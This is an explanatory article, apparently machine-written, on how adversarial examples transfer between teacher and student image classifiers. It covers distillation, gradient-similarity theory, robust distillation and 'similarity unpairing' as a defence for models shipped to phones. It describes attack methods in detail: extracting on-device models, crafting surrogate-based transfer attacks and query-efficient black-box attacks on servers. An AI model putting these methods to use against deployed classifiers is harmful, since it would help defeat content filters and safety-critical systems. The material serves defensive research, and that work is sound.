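# Distilling a teacher model into a student to reduce transfer of adversarial examples, and why black-box attacks still succeed

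## Teachers, students and how adversarial examples pass between them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An example made to fool one neural network often fools another, even if its maker never had access to the second network. This transfer tends to be stronger the more alike the two networks are. Developers often derive one network, the student, from another, the teacher, and the two usually resemble each other closely. An attacker with access to either one can develop adversarial examples on it and then use them against the other. One family of defences tries to make such attacks less effective by reducing the resemblance, during the student's training or afterwards.

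The standard example is a picture of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave to the image classifier GoogLeNet in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then shifted every value that way by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. A person can't see the change, but it switched the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon", as described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The limit on the change, here 0.007, is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. Some papers apply it to the largest change in any one pixel, others to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

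The recipe behind the panda is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x,y))$$

Here ℓ is the model's loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label y, and ∇ₓℓ is the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version of FGSM that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Both attacks as described are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack takes steps that lower the loss for one chosen wrong class.

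Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change matters because its effects add up across inputs. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so even a very small ε can produce a large shift in the output.

### What the attacker can see

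Computing ∇ₓℓ requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, and white-box attacks often succeed close to 100% of the time. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has to find another way to choose which direction to perturb the input.

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker makes the example on a surrogate, a model they hold, and sends it to the hidden target without testing it there first. The attacker can instead query the target. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, the attack is still possible but often needs many more queries. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) concentrates on a combination of the two, which uses the surrogate's gradient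 as a transfer prior, a first guess that the queries then correct. An attacker can also train a surrogate on the target's answers, which amounts to distilling the target without permission. Any of these is an adaptive attack if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

### How developers make a student

The word "student" covers models that come about in quite different ways, and the differences affect how much an attacker gains.

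Knowledge distillation, in the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trains the student to reproduce the teacher's whole set of output probabilities. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ beforehand makes the result softer. Take logits of 10, 5 and 0 for "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot". At τ = 1 the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so a student trained on them gets little beyond "BMW". At τ = 5 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers becomes visible. With the softening written out, the loss that Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues state in *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) is

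$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\tau}\,\|\,q^{\tau})$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy between the student's probabilities q and the correct label y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's softened probabilities q^τ lie from the teacher's, p^τ. The weight α balances the two terms. (Hinton and colleagues used a cross-entropy in the second term too, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the student.) The factor τ² offsets the shrinking of the soft term's gradient at high temperature. Without it, the gradient with respect to a student logit is (q^τ − p^τ)/τ, and at high temperature the difference q^τ − p^τ also shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. At τ = 20 the gradient would shrink by a factor of about 400.

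Distillation works well. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the soft outputs of a large teacher, which made 67. Other versions of distillation match the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs, and *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) used the technique itself as a defence. The distillation loss fits the student's outputs at the training images. It has no term for the input gradient, so it does not directly constrain how those outputs change away from the training images, though distilled students do often share their teacher's weak points.

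A student can also copy its teacher's layers directly. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) studied students that copy all but the last of the teacher's N layers, add a new final layer for their own classes, and are trained with the first K layers frozen. K can range from zero, where every layer is trained, to N − 1, where only the new layer is. Copying layers reduces the amount of training data a student needs. With a public face-recognition model as teacher and ten images per person, their student distinguished 65 people with 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

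Compression modifies an existing network so that it needs fewer computing resources. Quantisation stores the weights and activations in fewer bits, and pruning deletes connections, about half of them in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Unlike distillation, neither needs a new round of training. In their comparison, the quantised and pruned copies had the input gradients closest to the original's, and the distilled students' gradients were less similar.

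### Which of the pair is public

In the first arrangement, the teacher is public and the student is private. A company downloads a well-known model, adapts it and hides the result. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker the teacher's weights, knowledge of which layers the student's owner had frozen, and as little as one query to the student. The attacker alters a source image until the teacher's internal values at layer K match those of a chosen target image. Because the student's first K layers are the teacher's, a perfect match would give the student's later layers identical inputs, so the student would label both images the same whatever the weights in those layers. Small changes to the image can't produce a perfect match, so the attacker gets as close as possible. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* also assumes that the attacker has only the pre-trained model. Figures from this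 arrangement are for attacks made on the teacher and tested on the student.

In the second arrangement, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the student and tests them on the teacher. A provider keeps a large, accurate model on its server and publishes a small version for phones. Hong and colleagues give the example of an image host that screens uploads for banned content. The attacker extracts the small model from a device, gets its gradients, and uses them to attack the model on the server.

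Hong and colleagues required only that publishing the small model not make the server more vulnerable, since an attacker could always train an unrelated surrogate. They did not require the server itself to be robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, PGD examples made on a freshly trained ResNet50 did about two thirds as much damage to a separately trained ResNet50 as a white-box attack did. A defence in this arrangement should be judged against that figure rather than zero.

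### The gradient account of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how much a transferred example hurts. Write g for the target's input gradient and ĝ for the surrogate's. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately δ·g. The attacker cannot see g, so the best available step of length ε points along ĝ, that is, δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting gives

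$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The rise is the length of the step, times the length of the target's gradient, times the cosine.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 4. With white-box access, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by 2. With a surrogate, the loss rises by 1.2 if the cosine is 0.6 and by 0.2 if it is 0.1. Suppose also that the target gave the correct class a probability of 0.9. Under cross-entropy loss, a rise of 0.2 lowers that probability to about 0.74, so the predicted label stays the same. A rise of 1.2 lowers it to about 0.27, and another class may well now be more probable.

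Making the teacher and student less similar lowers the cosine between their gradients. A defence that changes only the published model doesn't change the length of the target's gradient, so an attacker who finds another surrogate with a cosine of 0.6 gets the full 1.2 back. This also explains why it matters which model is the surrogate. Swapping the two models' roles leaves the cosine at any given image the same, but their gradient lengths can differ. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one hardened by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

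The evidence for the formula is decent. Demontis and colleagues tested it on small two-class models that separate handwritten eights from nines, and found that the better the gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to the white-box result. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks on CIFAR-10, where the cosine of the input gradients predicted vulnerability better than the similarity of outputs or internal activations. On the formula's other factor, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that adversarial examples with a larger input gradient on the target transferred better, regardless of how the attacker made them. Its experiment used local stand-ins because the commercial services under study do not expose their gradients.

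### Where the approximation fails

The formula treats the loss as linear, which is reasonable when the step is short or the loss curves little, and doubtful otherwise. *TRS* (2021) and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) both derive lower bounds on transfer that depend on the models' smoothness as well as the similarity of their gradients. In the *TRS* analysis, the link between similarity and transfer weakens as the models become less smooth. A smaller complication is that attacks with a per-pixel limit step along the sign of the gradient, so the cosine is a proxy for the exact quantity.

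Multi-step attacks are a bigger problem, because the cosine between surrogate and target gradients at the clean image describes only the first step. A defender who lowers it there may still be vulnerable to later steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the two gradients along iterative attacks and found that they could drift further apart after the first few iterations. In targeted attacks, according to *S$^4$ST* (2024), the surrogate soon assigns the chosen class a probability near 1, its gradient shrinks, and its features become less aligned with those of the black-box models. Both effects hurt a naive attacker, but both papers propose ways to overcome them.

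Surrogates sometimes beat white-box access, although the formula implies that they cannot, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The hardened network in Goodfellow and colleagues' test misclassified 17.9% of the examples made on itself and 19.6% of those made on the ordinary network. Demontis and colleagues also saw surrogates win in some attacks on training data, and their explanation was that a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to better solutions than the target's own rugged loss does. The same problem arises with gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model, so a low cosine against a masked gradient proves very little. The formula only partly covers the feature-matching attack of Wang and colleagues, because that attack never uses a loss on the student's classes, which the teacher may not have.

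### How the experiments keep score

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model that also fool another. Papers measure transfer in different ways, and their numbers are not interchangeable. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only examples that fooled the surrogate. If P examples did so and Q of those also fool the target, the rate is Q/P. Lukyanov and colleagues are stricter and require both models to give the same wrong label. Hong and colleagues report a relative fooling rate, which divides the accuracy the target loses to transferred examples by the accuracy it loses to white-box ones. If a target falls from 90% to 27% under transfer and to 0% under a white-box attack, the relative rate is 0.7.

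Query attacks are measured by queries per success, the number of calls to the hidden model needed to produce a working example. Published averages need careful reading because they may include failed attempts. Hong and colleagues stopped each attempt at 4,000 queries. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet50, with no surrogate to help, the attack averaged 3,047 queries and succeeded on 28% of images. That average seems to include the failures, since the 72% of attempts that failed at 4,000 queries each already contribute 2,880 to it. If so, the successful attempts took only about 600 queries each, and a higher average can mean that more attempts failed even if the successful ones took no more queries.

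Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) and training time measure the drawbacks of the defence. Hong and colleagues count training time in epochs, or full passes over the training data. If neither mattered, the problem would be trivial. As Hong and colleagues point out, a provider could train its small model on different data, with a different architecture and a separate training set-up, and that model would give an attacker nothing they could not have built themselves. But the provider would then have two systems to maintain, and the small model would probably be less accurate.

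## What ordinary distillation passes on to the student

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, measured how much a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses. Working mainly on ImageNet, they trained two kinds of student with the same architecture for each teacher, one by distillation and one on the labels alone. They then attacked both with images made to fool the teacher, as an attacker would if only the teacher were public.

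The experiment started with 5,000 random test images, each altered with five steps of iterative FGSM computed on the teacher. About 85% of the altered images fooled the teacher, and only those were kept. The reported fooling rates are therefore transfer rates among examples that had already fooled the teacher, which served as the surrogate.

The study compared three ways of distilling. The first, from Hinton and colleagues, trains the student to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 4. The second, called Hint, penalises the squared difference between an intermediate layer of the student and one of the teacher. The third, contrastive representation distillation (CRD), uses the last features before the classifier. It pulls the student's features for an image towards the teacher's features for the same image and pushes them away from the teacher's features for images of other classes.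 The table gives the percentage of adversarial images made using the teacher that fooled each student.

| Dataset | Images made on (teacher) | Tested on (student) | Independent | Output matching | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
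| ImageNet | ViT | ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-2 | ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 62.6 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13 | VGG8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 46.1 |

Distillation raised the transfer rate in every pair of convolutional networks, by 4 to 17 points on ImageNet and by 7 to 31 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. But most of the transfer occurred even without distillation. Adversarial images made on the ResNet50 fooled the output-matched ResNet18 52% of the time and one trained without a teacher 44% of the time. A defence that removed everything the student inherited, and nothing else, would lower the rate by about 8 points in this case.

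The effect nearly disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer (ViT), an architecture that splits the image into patches and has no convolutional layers. Neither a difference in architecture nor a low weight on the teacher's outputs is enough to explain this, because the rate rose by 7 points when a ResNet18 was distilled from a VGG19 with the teacher's outputs weighted at only 0.1, against 0.9 for the labels. Ojha and colleagues think that the built-in biases of transformers and convolutional networks are too different for current distillation methods to overcome. They found some support for this when they distilled a Swin transformer into a ResNet18. The student's accuracy improved, but its features became more like the teacher's only at the output layer.

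### Inheritance or general fragility

Distillation might instead make a network easier to fool by any means, which would also explain the table. To test this, Ojha and colleagues attacked the VGG11 students from the VGG19 experiment with images made on an unrelated ResNet18. If the distilled students were easier to fool in general, these images should have fooled them more often than the independent student, just as the VGG19's images had.

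Control images made on a ResNet18 fooled the distilled VGG11s only slightly more often than the independent one, 70.5% to 70.7% of the time versus 69.0%. That gap is under 2 points, compared with 7 to 17 for the VGG19 teacher's own images. Weak control images don't explain the small gap, because they fooled the independent student more often than the teacher's images did. So most of the extra vulnerability is specific to the teacher. The rest could be slight general fragility, weaknesses the ResNet18 and VGG19 share, or noise. The control covered only one teacher-student pair, with two training runs per method, so it can't settle which.

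In a second check, Ojha and colleagues tested whether distilled students are closer to the teacher only because they are usually slightly more accurate than independent ones. They picked distilled ResNet18s with about the same clean accuracy as the independent one (69.2% to 70.1%, against 70.0%). Adversarial images made on the ResNet50 teacher still fooled the distilled students more often than the independent one.

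### Why matching outputs carries over the weak points

Suppose the teacher and student are both linear models, and the teacher scores an input x with m components as w·x + b. A label gives only the side of the boundary x falls on, and many boundaries fit the same labels. The teacher's score also indicates how far x is from the boundary. Each score gives one linear equation in the student's m + 1 unknowns, so a student that matches the teacher's scores at m + 1 suitable training points must have exactly the teacher's w and b. The input gradient of a linear score is w, so the cosine between the two models' gradients is 1 and every adversarial example transfers.

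Deep networks have no such guarantee, but a distilled student can still come to resemble its teacher on images unlike those it trained on. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on grey, coloured and textured versions of the MNIST digits and distilled it using only the grey ones. They then took planes through random triples of images and measured how much the teacher's and student's predictions overlapped on each plane. On coloured digits, which no student had trained on, the overlap was 0.42 for an independent student, 0.67 after output matching and 0.80 after Hint. On the grey digits, it was above 0.9 for all of them. Distillation therefore increased the resemblance mostly away from the training images, where adversarial examples also lie.

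Distillation also passes on errors deliberately trained into a teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a text model trained to write "tha" for "the" passed the error to its students, more strongly as the weight on distillation rose. This error is not an adversarial example, but the result is consistent with students inheriting a teacher's faults more generally.

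### Robustness can pass on as well

A student that copies its teacher's responses near the training images should also copy good responses. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019). They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under attack. They used 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, and made and tested the adversarial examples on the same model, so their figures are white-box results, not transfer rates.

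A student can inherit much of its teacher's robustness even when it is distilled only on clean images. An adversarially trained ResNet18 teacher had a robust accuracy of 44.5%. A second ResNet18 distilled from it this way reached 40.1%, and a much smaller MobileNetV2 reached 38.2%. Students of an ordinary ResNet18 had 0.0%, like their teacher. Random flips and crops helped, apparently because they gave the student the teacher's outputs at more points. A MobileNetV2 student reached only 32.1% without them.

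Robustness passes to the student much less reliably than vulnerability does. It transferred well only when almost all of the loss came from the teacher. Putting 1% of the weight on the true labels cut the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 28.4%, and putting 5% on them cut it to 9.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. Some teachers passed on little robustness even with no weight on the labels. An adversarially trained WideResNet with 45.8% robust accuracy produced a MobileNetV2 with 5.5%, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.4% produced a student with 1.3%. A student that only roughly copies a vulnerable teacher is still vulnerable in many of the same places. Roughly copying a robust teacher may not make the student robust, because an attacker needs only one direction that works.

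To make the result reliable, Goldblum and colleagues changed what the student has to match. In adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the student must reproduce the teacher's clean output even when its own input is under attack. With α again as the weight on the labels, p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,q^{\tau}(x+\delta)\big)$$

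where δ is the change, within the budget, that most increases the student's own error. Training finds a fresh δ for every image with ten steps of PGD and then updates the weights. From the same ResNet18 teacher, the MobileNetV2 now reached 50.2%, more than its teacher and more than the 46.9% of a MobileNetV2 that they had adversarially trained without one. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.6%, against 22.8% without a teacher.

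With a WideResNet teacher, ARD took 41 hours on one graphics card, the same as adversarial training, while clean distillation took only about 5. Much of ARD's gain comes from the adversarial examples used in training rather than from the teacher. ARD from an ordinary, non-robust ResNet18 still gave a MobileNetV2 with 44.6%, and a robust teacher adds about 6 points.

### When a robust teacher fails its student

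In later versions of adversarial distillation, more robust teachers often produced less robust students. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used six methods to distill fifteen public robust models into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The most robust teacher scored 73.7%, but its students averaged 43.2%, lower than the 46.5% a ResNet-18 reached without a teacher when trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The best students, at 51.9%, came from a teacher that scored only 56.9%.

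What separated good teachers from bad ones was how they responded to examples made on the student. Write f for the teacher's output probabilities, δ_S for the change that best attacks the student and δ_T for the one that best attacks the teacher. Lee and Chung call an image transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

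that is, if the student's attack moves the teacher's output closer to where the teacher's own worst case would put it than to where it started. This doesn't require the teacher to make a mistake. Take a two-class problem in which the teacher gives the right class 0.95 on the clean image, 0.55 under its own worst-case attack and 0.70 under the student's. The two divergences are about 0.32 and 0.05, so the image counts as transferable, and the teacher is right all three times.

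By this definition, 98% of training images were transferable for the teacher with the best students, and 20% for the most robust teacher. Across all fifteen teachers, the correlation between the transferable share and the students' average robust accuracy is about 0.94. The teacher's own robustness correlates with that accuracy at about −0.3. The proposed explanation is that a teacher unaffected by the student's attacks returns nearly the same confident answer for every attacked image, which gives the student little information beyond the label. The student then fits the attacks in its training set and does worse on new ones.

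It is less clear whether low transferability causes the failure. Lee and Chung gave more weight to images on which the student's attack left the teacher uncertain, an easily computed proxy for transferability. With one of the poor teachers, this raised robust accuracy to 50.4%, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier method. But their version also averages the student's weights over the later epochs of training, and the earlier method reached 48.2% with the same averaging. In another test, they continued training on either the 4,839 transferable images or the 45,161 others, which gave 44.0% and 43.1%. Strikingly, a tenth of the data did as well as the rest, but the difference is small.

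In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) revise their earlier explanation and call the shortage of transferable examples a symptom. They trained sixty ResNet-18s in six ways and found 5,217 training images that all sixty misclassified. For a much larger WideResNet, the number was 1,559. They argue that a strong teacher is confident about such images because it uses features that the small student cannot represent. The student can match that confidence only by memorising noise, and the noise makes it vulnerable. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network. If they are right, a teacher's uncertainty on the images its student can't learn matters more than transfer itself.

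### Whether this conflicts with lowering transfer

These examples transfer from student to teacher, the route open to an attacker when only the student is public. Lee and Chung's advice seems to favour resemblance between the two models. Similarity unpairing, a kind of fine-tuning, tries to remove that resemblance.

The two aims are mostly compatible because "transferable" means something different in each. A defender wants fewer student-made examples that the teacher gets wrong, while Lee and Chung count examples that shift the teacher's output. Their best teacher classified 85.2% of clean test images correctly and 56.9% under AutoAttack, so even a strong direct attack overturned only about a third of its correct answers. An attack made through the student would ordinarily do no better, whatever share of the images counts as transferable. A robust teacher and student can be sensitive to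 nearly all the same directions (a high cosine in the gradient account) and still give an attacker little help, because the teacher's gradient is small and a small step in those directions seldom changes the predicted class.

A provider who wants a student that is both robust and unlike its teacher faces a tension between those goals. IGDM, the best earlier method in Lee and Chung's comparison, trains the student's output to change under a small perturbation in the same way as the teacher's, which comes close to matching their input gradients. Fine-tuning that later drives those gradients apart might undo some of the robustness gained by matching them. The provider could avoid this problem by training the student adversarially without a teacher, but the student would lose some robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2 lost about 3 points that way on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100.

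## Making a published small model unlike the private model it came from

When a provider keeps a large model private on its server and ships a small version to phones, every user can use the small model as a surrogate for crafting attacks on the large one. Hong and colleagues examined this arrangement across 19 networks and found that the small model made the large one up to 100 times more vulnerable. They proposed similarity unpairing, which leaves the large model unchanged and fine-tunes the small one before release to make it less similar to the large one.

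### Getting gradients out of a phone

The attacker needs the small model's input gradients. Many apps ship their models in formats such as TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), which can run a network but don't supply its gradients. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) points out that this is a weak barrier because the files still contain the architecture and weights. REOM, a tool introduced in the same paper, automatically converted 92.6% of 244 TFLite models into a form open to white-box attack. It raised the attack success rate from 10.23% with earlier surrogate-based attacks to 89.03%, using changes a hundred times smaller. These attacks targeted the model on the device, so the figures don't measure how well the same examples would work on a server.

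Attackers can also copy a model out of a phone's memory while an app is running, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on mobile devices. Some defences run part of the model in a hardware-isolated area of the phone, but Huang and colleagues judge the existing protections to be partial and resource-intensive. Similarity unpairing doesn't depend on these protections, because it assumes that attackers will get the small model and aims to make it less useful to them.

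Some providers split one network between the phone and the cloud instead of shipping a separate small model. Rossolini et al. (2025) found that the intermediate features the phone sends to the cloud can help an attacker build a highly transferable surrogate. Unpairing doesn't apply here because the layers on the phone are part of the target, so changing them changes the target.

### What a surrogate's gradient is worth in queries

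The simplest attack is to run PGD on the small model and send the result to the server. Compression does little to prevent this. Adversarial examples made on even heavily pruned networks still work on the original. For quantised networks, the transfer rate depends strongly on the number of bits.

An attacker who can also query the server can do better. Hong and colleagues used the prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF) from *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019). P-RGF is designed for servers that return enough information to compute the loss.

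Without a surrogate, the attacker picks a random direction, moves the image a tiny distance along it, and sees how much the server's loss changes. This gives the slope of the loss in that direction. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging over q directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient, but a poor one, because an image has so many input values. If D is the number of input values, the formula that Cheng and colleagues derive for the estimate's error corresponds to a squared cosine with the true gradient of

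$$\frac{q}{D+q-1}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so 50 queries give a cosine of only about 0.13.

P-RGF tilts the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient. If v is that gradient scaled to length 1 and r is a random direction at right angles to it, also of length 1, each query tests

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the tilt. The best value of λ depends on the cosine between v and the server's gradient, which the attacker can estimate. One query along v gives the slope in that direction, a few random queries give the approximate length of the server's gradient, and dividing the first by the second gives the cosine.

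If the cosine is high enough, the best λ is 1, and the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged and skips the q queries for that step. With q = 50, the threshold cosine is about 0.18 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.02 for ImageNet, whose images have about 270,000 input values in Cheng and colleagues' set-up.

The same analysis gives an exchange rate between similarity and queries. For a surrogate whose gradient has cosine cos θ with the server's, the number of random queries that would give an equally good estimate is

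$$q = (D-1)\,\frac{\cos^2\theta}{1-\cos^2\theta}$$

The table applies this formula to the two image sizes.

| Cosine between small and large model's gradients | Equivalent random queries per step, CIFAR-10 | Equivalent random queries per step, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 90,000 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 11,250 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 2,727 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 677 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 108 |

These are idealised figures for a single step, and a real attack takes many steps. But they show that a moderate change in similarity can greatly change the number of queries. Cutting the cosine from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the usefulness of the surrogate's gradient by a factor of about 130.

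Unpairing probably has to go much further for large images than for small ones. At a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the small model hardly helps, since 50 guided queries are only about as good as 59 unguided ones. At the same cosine on ImageNet, its gradient is far better than one estimated from 50 random queries.

### The unpairing objective

Since the cosine of the input gradients predicted vulnerability best in Hong and colleagues' experiments, it is the natural thing for a defence to lower. Write g for the large model's input gradient at a training image and ĝ for the small model's. For a distilled student, the simplest form of the objective is

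$$L_{\text{unpair}} = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\cos(\hat g, g)$$

with both terms averaged over the training images. The first term keeps the student accurate. It can be the cross-entropy with the correct labels, the distillation loss, or both. The second term is large when the two gradients point the same way, so minimising it turns the student's gradient away from the teacher's. The weight β sets how much accuracy the provider is willing to risk for a given drop in similarity. The teacher's weights are frozen, which makes g a fixed vector for each image, and only ĝ changes.

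The cosine doesn't depend on the length of either gradient, so the student can't lower it just by becoming flatter around the training images, a common form of gradient masking.

As written, the second term is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, at a cosine of −1. This would defeat the provider's purpose, because an attacker who knows the gradient is exactly backwards can reverse it. P-RGF does this automatically, and its best λ depends only on the square of the cosine, so a student with a cosine of −0.5 is as useful to the attacker as one with 0.5. The provider should aim for a right angle, for example by penalising the squared cosine.

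Each training step also takes more computation than usual. Training has to compute second derivatives, because it differentiates the student's input gradient with respect to the student's weights. The provider also needs the teacher's input gradient for every image, which means running the larger network both forwards and backwards. The provider can compute the teacher's gradients once and store them if the training images stay the same in every epoch, but not if the images are randomly cropped or flipped each time.

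### Why the outputs have to stay close

In the distillation experiments, Hong and colleagues lowered only the similarity of the input gradients. Pushing the outputs apart would work directly against distillation, as the loss makes clear. Its second term is (1 − α)τ² times the divergence between the teacher's softened outputs and the student's. Suppose the provider adds a term that rewards the same divergence with weight γ. The two combine into

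$$\big((1-\alpha)\tau^2 - \gamma\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\tau}\,\|\,q^{\tau})$$

If γ is the smaller of the two weights, the result is just weaker distillation. If it is the larger, training pushes the student away from the teacher's answers, which defeats the provider's purpose in distilling it.

Two networks can give the same output at an image and still have different input gradients there. Suppose the student's score equals the teacher's plus an extra function that is zero at every training image but has a nonzero gradient at each of them. The two models then have identical scores on the training set but different gradients. If the extra function's gradient is perpendicular to the teacher's and three times as long, the cosine between the student's and teacher's gradients is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

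A linear student that matches its teacher at enough points must have the same gradient. Even a deep student has less freedom to have a different gradient if it also matches the teacher on shifted and flipped versions of each image.

The example also shows that a low cosine can have two causes. The student may have lost its sensitivity to the direction that hurts the teacher, which is what the provider wants. Or it may have kept that sensitivity and added larger slopes in other directions, as in this example, where the student's gradient is now more than three times as long as the teacher's. The added slopes make the student easier to attack directly. The provider can't tell from the cosine at the training images which of these has happened.

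### Before, during or after distillation

Hong and colleagues tried unpairing at three points in the process, including with a ResNet50 teacher and a ResNet18 student.

To unpair the teacher first, the provider fine-tunes a copy of it until the copy's gradients differ from the original's, then distills the student from the copy. The server has to keep running the original. If it ran the altered copy instead, attackers would again have a student distilled from the model they were targeting. The provider pays to fine-tune a large network on top of the usual distillation, although it could use one altered copy for several students. The student may still pick up some of the original's weak points, because it is trained to match a copy that gives much the same answers as the original.

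To unpair during distillation, the provider adds the gradient term to the distillation loss from the start. This needs no separate stage, but every training step has to compute the extra derivative and the teacher's gradient. The student also has to learn the task while the two loss terms conflict, so a badly chosen β could spoil the whole run.

Unpairing afterwards means fine-tuning a finished student for a few epochs. It takes the least extra work of the three and separates the two problems. The provider can measure the student's clean accuracy before and after, try several values of β from the same starting point, and go back to the original student if accuracy drops too much. It also works for a student already in use, as long as the provider can replace the published version, though users and attackers may keep the old one.

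### How much it helped, and the robust alternative

Across the 19 networks, similarity unpairing reduced transfer from the small model to the large one by up to 90% and raised the number of queries an attacker needed by a factor of 10 to 100. The increase in queries is consistent with the relationship above, in which a tenfold drop in the cosine means the attacker needs about 100 times as many queries.

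That increase is limited because an attacker can always ignore the small model. Without it, the attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 took about 3,000 queries on average, so a hundredfold increase to that level would have had to start from about 30. The largest gains are therefore best read as undoing most of the help the small model gave, and they don't mean that the server is hard to attack.

Hong and colleagues also compared unpairing with adversarially robust distillation, which lowered the large model's vulnerability by a similar amount but reduced accuracy by 10 to 15%. A loss of that size is to be expected from adversarial training. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet18 reached 94.75% clean accuracy, while an adversarially trained one reached 76.54%. Robust distillation also took about eight times as long as clean distillation in their experiments with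 a WideResNet teacher. A few epochs of unpairing should take much less time, even with the second derivative to compute.

The extra work of making a student robust also makes it harder to fool on the phone itself, whereas an unpaired student has no particular protection against someone who holds its weights. A company that only wants to protect an upload filter on its server can accept that weakness. If the phone's model does safety-critical work, such as recognising traffic signs, the company would need robustness as well.

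Robust training is also an indirect way to reduce transfer, and in Goodfellow and colleagues' early test, the hardened network was a more effective surrogate than the undefended one. A provider that chooses robust distillation should still measure how often adversarial examples transfer from its student to the model on its server.

### Attacks that still work

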